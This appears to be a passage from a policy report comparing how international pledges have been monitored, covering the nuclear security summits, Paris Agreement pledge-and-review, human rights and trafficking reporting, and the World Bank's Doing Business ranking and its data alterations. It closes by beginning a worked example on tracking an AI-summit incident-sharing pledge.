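At least eight of the 67 house gifts from 2010 described work that governments had finished before the summit. Chile had shipped out its last 18 kg of highly enriched uranium in March 2010, Finland had hosted an IAEA security review in June 2009, and Britain had ratified a treaty on nuclear terrorism in September 2009. The others were new laws in Armenia, Egypt and Malaysia, and port security agreements that Italy and the United Arab Emirates had signed with the United States.

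Without these eight, the completion rate falls only slightly, to about 77%, so they do not explain why it was high. But many of the remaining pledges may also have followed existing plans. *Deal Reached With Ukraine On Uranium At Nuclear Talks* (2010), a news report, says the White House spokesman stated that the United States had sought Ukraine's uranium for more than ten years. Ukraine had also already converted its Kyiv reactor to safer fuel, which removed one reason to keep the old kind.

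### Small, separate tasks

Most house gifts were tasks that one government could complete, such as hosting a workshop or joining an international group. Argentina, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam promised to join the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and all four joined within three months. Russia and the United States promised to sign a protocol on disposing of surplus plutonium and did so at the summit. The protocol commits each country to dispose of at least 34 tonnes, but the pledge required only that they sign it.

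Even a clearly defined pledge can be hard to fulfill when the leader who makes it does not control the result. Ratifying a treaty is a very clear task, yet the United States failed to ratify two by 2012 because Congress had not passed the necessary legislation. France and Argentina were late with ratifications too. The Arms Control Association's *States Make New Nuclear Security Pledges* (2012) also lists unfinished reactor conversions in Kazakhstan and the United States, which depended on a suitable new fuel.

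The evidence on gift baskets has the same limits. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Williams, 2014) found that baskets with specific actions had made more progress than vague ones, and a report of the same title (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2015) found the same for the next set. These findings support using clear indicators, but neither report scored the baskets or accounted for difficulty, and some of the specific actions were as easy as holding a meeting.

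One of the more precise gift baskets missed its deadline. In 2012, Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to support ending the use of highly enriched uranium in European production of medical isotopes by 2015. By March 2015, the work was expected to take until at least 2017.

### American money and technical help

Ukraine got a good deal for its uranium. The United States supplied replacement fuel and agreed to build a research facility in Kharkiv, and Cann, Davenport and Balza expected the assistance to exceed $60 million. Some of the replacement fuel arrived before the old fuel left, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fresh HEU fuel removed from Ukraine* (2010), so the Kyiv institute did not have to rely on a promise. Britain also contributed money. Canada provided about $5 million towards a similar removal in Mexico, completed before the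 Seoul summit.

Countries outside the summits are a rough test of whether aid alone could have achieved this. Between Obama's 2009 speech and early 2012, an American programme cleared six places of highly enriched uranium, three of which (Libya, Serbia and Taiwan) never took part in the summits. Uzbekistan and Austria, which didn't take part either, sent uranium away in late 2012. The programme could evidently arrange removals even when no leader had to report to a summit.

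The prospect of a summit invitation did not always secure delivery. In December 2010 Belarus promised to eliminate its stock of highly enriched uranium before the Seoul summit, and the United States promised money and technical help. South Korea indicated that it would invite Belarus if Belarus kept its promise. About 85 kg had already left, but in August 2011 Belarus stopped the shipments in retaliation for American sanctions, with nearly 100 kg remaining (Pomper 2011, *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table*). The remaining stock included enough of the most highly enriched material for one or two weapons.

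Belarus's pledge does not count against the 80%, because Belarus did not attend the 2010 summit. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Belarus Agrees to Remove All HEU* (2010), the White House would invite Belarus only if it promised to give up the uranium, which Belarus refused to do at the time. If the hosts set similar terms for other countries, they may have raised the delivery rate by excluding reluctant governments.

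Aid explains much less about the other pledges. The six donors to the IAEA fund were spending their own money, and Britain needed no American help to receive a security review.

### Having to face the other leaders

Cann, Davenport and Parker call the next summit a "forcing mechanism" because no leader wanted to look weak on security in front of the others. Ukraine's last shipment of enriched uranium crossed the border one day before the Seoul summit opened, which supports their view. *Last consignment of enriched uranium leaves Ukraine* (2012), a news item based on Reuters, describes the date as deliberate.

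The deadline had less effect when the whole group was responsible for the task. The Seoul communiqué called for an amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material to enter into force by 2014, but it took until 2016 for enough countries to ratify it. Many of those countries had never attended a summit, so the participants could not have met the deadline alone.

The summits probably affected when governments acted more than whether they did. Aid and earlier negotiations made removals like Ukraine's possible, and the approaching summit gave officials a deadline they could not easily move. Cann, Davenport and Parker themselves write that the summits "accelerated" long-held plans to return material. Earlier removal still reduces the risk of theft, because thieves have less time to act.

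By 2016 countries had removed or eliminated more than 1,500 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, only roughly a thousandth of the world's stock. That comparison somewhat understates the achievement, since much of the stock is military and a few dozen kilograms are enough for a bomb. But a high delivery rate on house gifts is little evidence of progress on the material that the summits left out.

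### After the last summit

Russia declined to attend the 2016 summit. Its officials said the summits had achieved their aims, but BASIC (2016), a nuclear policy think tank, attributed the decision to worsening relations with the West. The other participants approved action plans for five existing bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, and set up a contact group of senior officials to continue the work.

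Pledging largely failed to move with them. The United States spent months trying to persuade governments to bring specific promises to an IAEA ministerial meeting in December 2016, with little success. Holgate blames, among other things, quarrels over disarmament and the IAEA's budget, resentment among countries excluded from the summits, and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy. The IAEA's larger membership was less of a problem than many had expected, because most of the arguments came from governments that had been active in the summits.

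Holgate wrote that by 2018 officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". In 2016, China and India had signed on to a joint pledge to follow IAEA security guidance, but there had been little action on it since.

There was also no obvious forum to replace the summits for reporting. In the same volume, Kees Nederlof, a retired ambassador, points out that the treaty on protecting nuclear material already required its members to tell the IAEA about their relevant laws, but only a small portion had done so. More than 90% of summit participants had filed voluntary reports when their leaders were about to meet. The two groups are not equivalent, because the treaty has about three times as many members, including many with little nuclear material. Even so, a legal duty to report evidently achieves little if no senior figure expects the report.

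The physical results lasted better than the practice of making pledges. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015 and 22 in 2018.

### How the AI summits compare

The AI summits have also used the next meeting as a deadline, most clearly for company safety frameworks. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Bello, Xue and colleagues credit much of the series' early success to its regular schedule and its ability to secure concrete promises. They also call the series "an improvised sequence of summits" that needs a more formal structure.

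Like the AI summits, the nuclear summits had no permanent secretariat, but they had more continuity. Officials from the participating countries met five times between the first two summits to prepare. In 2014 the hosts of the first three summits, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, jointly sponsored a gift basket. At the Paris AI summit, by contrast, France gave little space to the risk thresholds that ministers had promised at the AI summit in Seoul. The nuclear summits also kept to a fairly narrow subject, while the AI summits have moved from severe risks to almost everything governments want from AI.

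The AI summits have no national progress reports and no country-by-country list of pledges like the one from the 2010 nuclear summit. Both would be easy to copy, and the nuclear experience suggests that most governments might report without a legal duty if their leaders were due to meet.

Other advantages would be harder to reproduce. The United States had an established programme that could pay for removals and send technicians, and no AI summit has a comparable source of help. AI also has few indicators as reliable as a shipment of uranium. A government could promise to delete a dangerous model, but anyone with a copy could keep using it, and copies could leave the country without border guards detecting them.

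## Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

Countries made fewer pledges on nuclear security after their leaders stopped holding summits on it. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty that requires its members to make pledges and report, whether or not their leaders meet. Nearly every country has joined. Most now submit targets and reports, often late, but there is little evidence so far that reviewing these submissions makes countries cut emissions faster.

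The members, or "parties", aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government chooses its own target and the others examine its progress afterwards, an arrangement known as pledge and review.

### What the treaty requires

| Step | How often | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a target, officially a "nationally determined contribution" | Every five years | Yes |
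| Pursue policies aimed at meeting it | Continuously | Yes, but each government chooses the policies |
| Report emissions and progress in a common format | Every two years | Yes, with leeway for poorer countries |
| Go through an expert review and a discussion with other governments | After a report | Yes |
| Hit the target | By the target year | No |

Governments also hold a "global stocktake" every five years to compare countries' combined efforts with the temperature goal. The first ended in 2023. The stocktake does not assess countries individually, so a government can agree that the world is behind without admitting that its own country is.

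The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a target that it "intends to achieve", so a government that tries seriously but falls short has not broken the treaty. However, the International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that making the effort is a legal duty. A compliance committee can ask why a target or report is missing, but it must be "non-punitive". A government can also leave the treaty, as the United States did in January 2026.

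Each target has an obvious owner and a deadline, but the indicators differ. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that some governments promised a level of total emissions, others a level per unit of economic output, and others a cut from what they would otherwise have emitted. With the last kind, a country can meet its target while its emissions rise. Expert reviewers check whether a government is achieving its target, but the rules bar them from judging whether the target was ambitious enough, so the official review does not assess depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

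### Late targets and late reports

Targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the deadline. According to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*, a campaign group's summary of UN findings, governments then had until 30 September. By that date, 64 had submitted or announced a new plan, but four of these had no emissions target for 2035. IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* (2025) records 11 more by 4 November.

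The total reached roughly 120 by the end of that month, when the year's UN climate conference closed. Much of the increase came from the European Union, whose single joint target counts for 28 parties. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) later counted 127 targets from 154 parties up to August 2026. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the next conference, puts the number at 167 parties by 18 November 2026, or about 86% of all parties.

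The duty to file thus got most governments to submit pledges eventually, but the deadline did little to make them file on time. A government loses almost nothing by filing late, and waiting lets it see what its rivals promise first.

The first progress reports were due on 31 December 2024, and fewer than half of the parties met that date. The same draft counts 140 reports nearly two years later, from just over 70% of the parties, and 112 completed expert reviews. Some of the missing reports are not late, because the poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose. The reporting rate is higher than the 52% of goals covered in the 2024 nutrition survey, but lower than at the nuclear summits, where reporting was voluntary.

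### Do policies match the targets?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected in October 2026 that the world would warm by 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies, and still by 2.6°C if governments met all their latest targets, according to RTL Today's *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, puts the two figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C.

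Governments are therefore not doing everything they promised, but the larger problem is that they promised too little. The table compares the emissions cuts they promised with the cuts needed, measured from 2025 levels. The figures for promised cuts come from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and those for needed cuts come from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of UNEP's summary.

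| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If governments meet their new targets | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Many countries still need stronger policies to meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, according to Rogelj's (2026) summary of UNEP's findings. The countries that are on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were already heading for. A tracker that scored only delivery would rank these countries highest. Climate Action Tracker deals with this problem by basing its projection on a country's existing policies when the target is weaker than those policies.

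UNEP's 2025 report found that the G20 countries were 2 to 4 billion tonnes short of their 2030 pledges, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. That gap is roughly 3% to 7% of world emissions.

Headline figures for the same pledges can differ considerably. A second UN report, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, found that the latest pledges would cut emissions by only 6% by 2035. That cut is relative to 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. If emissions grew by 0.8% a year after 2019, the average rate since 2016, a level 6% below 2019's would be about 10% below 2025's. This is close to the bottom of UNEP's range, so the different starting years probably explain most of the apparent disagreement.

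Changes from one year to the next need similar care. In 2025 UNEP projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if governments met their targets, so the 2026 figure looks much worse. RTL Today quotes one of the report's co-authors attributing the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) acknowledged that some of the improvement in the 2025 projection also came from new methods. The projection could therefore fall and then rise over three years even if a government's actions stayed the same.

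Nobody can yet give a delivery rate for the main Paris targets. Most governments set their earlier targets for 2030, and full reports on that year's emissions will probably not arrive before 2032.

### The experiment with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg had German students play a game to test whether review changes behaviour in this kind of system. Each player in a group of five had 15 red chips worth €1 each and five black chips worth 10 cents each, and could keep them or contribute them to a common pool. Each chip in the pool, of either colour, paid every player 5 cents. If the pool held 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so the risk reached zero only if the group contributed all 100 chips. The black chips represented cheap ways to cut emissions and the red chips expensive ones. A group had only 25 black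 chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up some red ones.

Once the pool has passed 50, adding one more red chip costs a player €1 and returns 45 cents, made up of 5 cents directly and 40 cents from the lower risk of losing €20. The player is 55 cents worse off, but all five players receive the 45 cents, so the group gains €2.25 from a €1 chip. Each player would earn €24 if everyone paid in everything and €14.50 if nobody paid in anything, including a fund that players could not spend on chips.

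Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then announced a pledge. They contributed in two rounds, and after the first round they could see what the others had given. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and the instructions did not mention climate change.

Ten groups played without review. In the other 29, players graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), and everyone saw the average grades, which did not affect players' earnings. These 29 groups differed only in when the grading took place.

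| When players graded one another | Group target | Pledges | Contributions | Lowest and highest pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | 35 and 78 chips |
| After pledging | Higher | Higher, on weaker evidence | No clear difference | 54 and 85 |
| Between the two rounds | No clear difference | Higher, on weaker evidence | No clear difference | 30 and 92 |
| At the end | Higher | Higher, on weaker evidence | 19% higher, borderline | 25 and 95 |

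Players proposed an average target of 79 chips without review, and about 13 more when they knew that grading would follow the pledges or come at the end. In Barrett and Dannenberg's estimates, a target 13 chips higher is associated with nearly three more chips pledged per player, but each extra chip pledged is associated with only about a third of a chip more in the pool. Higher pledges also led players to expect more of their partners and, as a result, to contribute more themselves. Review has no separate effect on contributions once the analysis controls for targets, pledges and expectations.

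The average chance of the €20 loss was 62% with grading at the end, down from 84%. That would be a worthwhile benefit if real. The experiment had only about ten groups of each kind and could easily have missed a modest effect, so the two results of "no clear difference" do not show that review had no effect.

### Why review might raise promises more than actions

Pledging in the game was free, but contributing a red chip cost a player a net 55 cents, even after the pool had passed 50. A player who cared only slightly about a good grade therefore had reason to pledge more, but would have had to value the grade at more than 55 cents to contribute another chip. In slides about the experiment, Barrett (2015) noted that review is "cheap talk" in theory and should not affect behaviour, although earlier experiments had shown that people respond to approval.

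Promising was even more attractive when players graded one another straight after pledging, because they had only the pledges to judge and gave better grades to those who pledged more. When they graded one another halfway through the game, grades depended on what players had paid in, and pledges no longer mattered. A head of government who announces a target for 2035 is in much the same position as players graded straight after pledging, because the praise comes this year and a successor will probably have to find the money.

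Review also did little about players who refused to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first round as a free rider. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six that failed completely had about ten. Other players saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second round. Transparency can therefore spread bad behaviour as well as good, because it shows willing contributors that others are not contributing.

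### From students to governments

Review probably has a weaker effect under the real treaty than it had in the laboratory, for several reasons. Governments express their targets in different units and start from different levels of wealth, so their pledges are harder to compare than those of the students, who all had identical chips. The treaty has nearly 200 parties, and the temptation to leave the work to others generally grows with group size. Cuts in one country can also push polluting industries into another, which had no equivalent in the game. Finally, the treaty's expert reviewers are not allowed to grade countries' ambition, whereas the students could grade one another's.

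Other differences suggest the opposite. The students knew one another only by letters from A to E and played for money once, so a bad grade had no consequences for them after the game. Governments meet every year and also answer to voters, courts and newspapers, which the game left out.

The direction of the result probably applies to governments better than its size does. Governments also find it easier to promise than to act, but a 19% difference among students can't be used to estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a review would save. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether pledge and review helps at all. *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation, although it could act as a safeguard.

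Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harmed cooperation and did not want governments to abandon it. They argued for adding agreements on particular gases and industries, backed by rewards and penalties such as special trade arrangements.

### The case for the Agreement

Defenders point first to the temperature projections. The draft decision from COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, declares that "the Paris Agreement is working". It says expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C, "according to some projections" made before the Agreement, to around 2.6°C if governments carry out their plans. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree on a "pact", so this statement is better read as a claim by supporters than as a joint finding. The statement also compares one of the higher early projections with a future in which every government carries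 out its plans.

Still, the outlook has improved. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that UNEP has credited the Agreement with a key role in this. Growth in world emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year after that, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts had predicted. Governments would have bought cheap solar panels without a treaty, though some might have bought fewer.

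The large improvement in projected warming is even harder to attribute to the Paris reviews, because on Climate Action Tracker's estimates it came before they began. The first stocktake ended only in 2023, and the first progress reports were not due until the end of 2024. From 2021 to 2024, Climate Action Tracker projected 2.6°C of warming under current policies. It now projects 2.7°C and describes climate action as having stalled for five years. Governments may have acted earlier because they expected to be reviewed, and the reviews have had little time to work. But the first round of targets since the stocktake did not change Climate Action Tracker's projection based on the 2030 and 2035 targets.

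The contents of the targets have improved more than the totals. UN News (2025) reported that 89% of the 64 new plans filed by September 2025 covered the whole economy, although governments that file early may be more careful than others. According to an earlier version of the UNFCCC draft, governments took up the stocktake's conclusions in their new targets. If so, this is the best sign that review influences governments, and what it influences is their promises, as in the experiment.

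The evidence on reporting capacity is stronger. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* defends the reporting system. By Aldy's count, fewer than a quarter of developing countries had reported after two years under the previous system. The 140 reports under the new system arrived in almost the same time. Even if they include reports from all of the roughly 40 industrialised countries, about 100 developing countries have reported, or around two-thirds.

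Those governments now have officials or consultants who can compile a national account of emissions, which a ministry needs to plan cuts or notice that a policy has failed. This is probably due in large part to the treaty's reporting duty, along with a decade of practice under the old rules and foreign funding. Whether better reports lead to better policy is a separate question, which researchers have had longer to study with human rights treaties.

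## Human rights reporting and country rankings

Governments have reported to the UN under its convention against torture since the late 1980s, long enough for researchers to compare countries that went through many reviews with countries that went through few. Researchers have made similar comparisons for the annual reports in which the United States grades other countries on human trafficking, and for the World Bank's former ranking of how easy countries made it to do business. None of these systems tracks voluntary summit pledges, since the convention is a binding treaty and the United States and the World Bank applied their own standards. But the studies come closer than any pledge tracker to isolating the effect of monitoring.

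| System | Countries studied | Comparison | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | 154, from 1988 to 2014 | More reviews against fewer | A human rights score two years later |
| US trafficking reports | Up to 160, from 2000 to 2011 | Graded against ungraded countries, and bad grades against good | Whether a country outlawed all forms of trafficking |
| Doing Business ranking | 134 | Before and after the first full ranking, in 2006 | The time, cost and paperwork needed to start a company |

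In each case, governments did more when someone monitored them, although the evidence for the business ranking is fairly weak. The World Bank ended that ranking in 2021, after an inquiry found that bank staff had altered the data for several countries.

### Questioning governments about torture

A government that joins the Convention against Torture must report within a year and then at least every four years. Its report covers matters such as criminal law, prison conditions and the number of complaints officials have investigated. A committee of independent experts elected by the member states then questions the government's representatives in person and publishes recommendations. Campaign groups can send "shadow reports" that contradict the official one, and the committee typically gets more than five for each government report.

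Many governments file late or not at all. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 members had never submitted their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 members were behind with a later report.

The governments that report may be the ones that would have improved anyway. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by Creamer and Simmons, found that governments were more likely to report if they were committed to human rights, had capable institutions and had neighbours that reported.

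In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by giving more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unexpected. They first estimated the probability of a review for each country and year from the country's wealth, population, political system, past human rights record and other characteristics. Roughly, a reviewed country that had a 25% chance of a review counts three times as much as one that had a 75% chance. The weighting makes the reviewed and unreviewed groups similar in every characteristic the researchers measured.

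A review in a given year was associated with a human rights score 0.150 standard deviations higher two years later, but this difference is barely distinguishable from zero and disappears in some versions of the model. Each additional review in a country's record was associated with a larger and clearly significant increase of 0.235. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in the year after its Orange Revolution of 2004.

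The model counts reviews but does not measure the quality of the reports, so it cannot show whether better reports lead to larger improvements. Democracies tend to admit their failings, while autocracies often whitewash theirs. Creamer and Simmons argue that even an evasive report is useful, because it gives the committee and campaigners a chance to present their own evidence. The number of shadow reports depended on how much torture there was, but hardly at all on the quality of the government's report.

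Records from Latin America show that a review can influence domestic politics. In 2004 the committee told Argentina to set up a national body to prevent torture, with the power to inspect prisons. Argentina's congress did not pass the law until 2012, after a visit from a UN subcommittee. One senator urged his colleagues to hurry because the UN's representatives would be coming back. In Chile, the committee called in 2009 for a legal definition of torture that matched the convention's. A first bill failed, and the law that passed in 2016 left out a clause ruling out amnesties and time limits on prosecuting torture. A tracker that checked either recommendation after two years would have recorded a failure.

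Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because its fairly free press and active campaign groups made it plausible that this kind of pressure would work. They do not expect it to work as well in stable autocracies, where people who use a report against the government risk repression.

The main objection to the study is that weighting cannot correct for anything the researchers did not measure, such as a new minister's determination to reform the police. They found that if reviewed countries would have scored 0.1 higher anyway, for unmeasured reasons, the effect of an additional review would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Creamer and Simmons think hidden differences are unlikely to overturn their findings, because the countries that never reported had started with better scores than the others, which one would not expect if only good performers took part. But Argentina's score rose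 by 0.267 in a single year under a reforming president, so a hidden difference of 0.1 does not seem far-fetched. The score also covers state killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, not only torture.

### Grading countries on human trafficking

The US State Department has published its Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. It puts countries with the best policies in Tier 1 and those with the worst in Tier 3. In 2004 it added a "watch list" between Tier 2 and Tier 3.

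The first report graded only 79 countries. Until 2009, the State Department generally included a country only if it had reliable information on more than 100 cases of trafficking there. Researchers could therefore compare graded countries with ungraded ones. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons looked at how soon countries passed a law against all forms of trafficking, with minimum sentences of three to five years. They controlled for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, neighbouring countries' laws and whether the country had ratified the UN's trafficking protocol.

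Graded countries were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as ungraded ones to pass such a law in any given year. If an ungraded country had a 2% chance, a graded one would have a 7% to 8% chance. The table shows how this varied by grade, using the version of the model that covers the most countries.

| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law, compared with an ungraded country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 3.4 times |
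| Tier 2 | 1.9 times, on weak evidence |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments react most when they fall below a visible line. Countries that dropped below it for the first time were about twice as likely to pass a law in the third year afterwards but no more likely in the first, which is plausible because legislation takes time. The high figure for Tier 1 is harder to explain. Kelley and Simmons suggest that well-graded governments wanted to keep their status, but these governments may already have been keener to act.

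The United States can also withhold aid from countries with bad grades, but it rarely does, partly because it often grants waivers. Kelley and Simmons found that receiving more American aid did not by itself make a country more likely to legislate, and that countries did not get more aid after passing a law. Even among countries that received no aid, those with a grade were about 2.2 times as likely to act as those without one. That estimate is smaller than the overall one and only weakly significant, so aid may account for some of the response. The threat of losing aid can also work even if the United States never carries it out, and a government might worry about its wider relations with Washington.

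The grades therefore do not show what a tracker could achieve through embarrassment alone, but they suggest that the prospect of losing aid was not the whole explanation. Pakistan's interior ministry, for example, announced that the country's removal from the watch list had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world".

The study has the same weakness as the one on torture, because the State Department did not choose countries at random. If it had graded countries that were already about to legislate, the apparent effect would not be real. Kelley and Simmons found no general sign of this. Inclusion depended mainly on the amount of trafficking and the information available, and countries with bad grades tended to have weaker civil liberties, which made them less likely to legislate. The results also held when Kelley and Simmons excluded members of the European Union, which required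 such laws. Still, the share of countries with a law against trafficking rose from under 10% to about 70% in little more than a decade, during a worldwide campaign on the issue. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their analysis cannot settle the question of cause.

The study also did not measure whether the police enforced these laws or whether fewer people were trafficked.

### Ranking countries for business

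The World Bank's Doing Business report assessed rules that affect small and medium-sized firms, for example by counting the days and procedures it takes to register a company. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, Doing Business grew from five indicators covering 133 countries to 12 covering 190, and ten of the 12 counted toward an overall ranking.

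The Bank published the data for several years before it ranked every country in 2006. Its staff had argued in 2005 that a single rank would create pressure because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Many governments wanted to rank higher. President Putin's decrees called for Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia aimed to rise from 109th to 40th. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that Rwanda had written one of the indicators into its national development strategy.

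*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested whether the ranking sped up reform by comparing four measures of how hard it was to start a company before and after 2006. All four were lower afterwards, but governments might have been reducing them anyway. After allowing for a steady trend, only two showed a break in 2006. Costs fell immediately by about 5% and the number of procedures by about 2%, and these effects could build up over later years. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

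The Bank ranked all the countries at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison. Anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 would therefore look like an effect of the ranking. But the Bank had already published the underlying data and, in 2005, a list of the best and worst performers. Some governments may have reacted to these, which would make the effect of monitoring look smaller than it was.

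Governments hoped that a better rank would attract investors. To test this, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. Some also learned that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. Those who saw the better rank rated themselves 1.1 points more likely to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw the worse one. But they were no more likely to recommend it than those who saw no rank, so the difference came from the bad rank putting people off. Investors making real decisions know far more about a country than these participants did, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

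### Reforming for the ranking

More than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They gained about 1.03 places in the ranking for each reform, while other countries gained 0.55. The committees seem to have been good at choosing reforms that would raise their countries' rankings.

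That is useful if the indicators measure the right things, but the Bank mostly assessed what the law said. A study that Doshi and colleagues cite compared the indicators with surveys of firms and found that firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. A government could rise in the ranking by rewriting a regulation that officials rarely followed. Trade unions objected that the index rewarded weaker protection for workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour indicators. Doshi and colleagues compare reforming for the ranking with teaching to the test, though they did not assess whether the reforms were good.

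### Changing the data

The ranking's influence also gave governments a reason to lobby the people who produced it. The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 reports. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how China's rank changed in the last days before publication.

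China had ranked 78th the year before, and its officials had complained for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, and China's support mattered. In October 2017 the finished report put China 85th. Its absolute score had improved, but other countries had improved more.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China would rank if the team counted Hong Kong's data as part of China's. It would have ranked 70th, but the Bank dropped the idea for political reasons. Another proposal was to use only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, but the same method would have raised other countries' scores too. A few of the report's managers then looked for data points they could plausibly dispute, and changed three. One was the credit China got for a law on secured loans, which suited their purpose because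 experts disagreed about the law and no other country had one like it. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point, which put it back in 78th place.

Machen and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from Kim's aides and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. They found no proof that Kim ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva denied asking the adviser who approved the final changes to get involved. By 2021 she headed the International Monetary Fund. Its board declared full confidence in her and said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*).

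For the 2020 report, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved. They also refused to count some of Azerbaijan's reforms, although their own checks had confirmed most of the country's reforms. According to the investigators, the official who gave the instructions defended the decision on Azerbaijan because he distrusted its government. An internal review later corrected the results. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that China should have been 85th, that Saudi Arabia should not have led the improvers and that Azerbaijan should have been in the top ten.

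Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the World Bank ended the index 15 months later (World Bank, 2021). The reform counts that Doshi and colleagues used stop in 2014, so the known alterations do not undermine their results.

Several features of the index made it easy to manipulate. Many countries had similar scores, so a small change could move a country several places. Experts could reasonably disagree about some of the data, as they did about the yes-or-no scores for AI companies' White House pledges. The Bank had few written rules on late changes, and senior managers saw the rankings before publication. It also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia, on how to improve the conditions it graded, which many staff saw as a conflict of interest. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, independent audits and keeping draft rankings within the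 team that produced them.

### When monitoring changed behaviour

Governments responded most clearly when they could satisfy an indicator by making a decision themselves. A parliament can outlaw trafficking, and a ministry can abolish a required form. Torture is harder to stop because police officers and prison guards may commit it without orders, and a single review made little difference to it. Similarly, grading in the climate experiment raised students' promises more than their contributions. These studies use different methods, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable, but none shows that monitoring quickly changed something a government found hard to control.

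Repeated reporting also helped. The trafficking report came out every year, and the effect of a first bad grade took two or three years to appear. Torture reviews showed a clear effect only as they accumulated. Repeated reviews let the committee make its recommendations more specific and ask what happened to the earlier ones.

People the government cared about also had to use the information. In Latin America these were legislators, journalists and campaign groups. For the business ranking they were investors, or at least governments believed they were. The trafficking grades came from a powerful country that collected information through its embassies year-round. A new tracker run by a small non-profit would lack that standing at first, so its grades would probably have less effect until legislators or customers began to use them.

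## How to write and track an AI pledge, with a worked example

One promise in the Paris Call of November 2026 would suit a trial of tracking. Its signers, which Government.nl lists as nine governments and nine companies, "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". According to Stanciuc, President Macron posted afterwards that everyone had promised to get better at sharing alerts about serious incidents. The declaration itself is weaker, because the signers only "recognize the value" of strengthening arrangements for sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents". It doesn't require anyone to send an alert or be ready to receive one.

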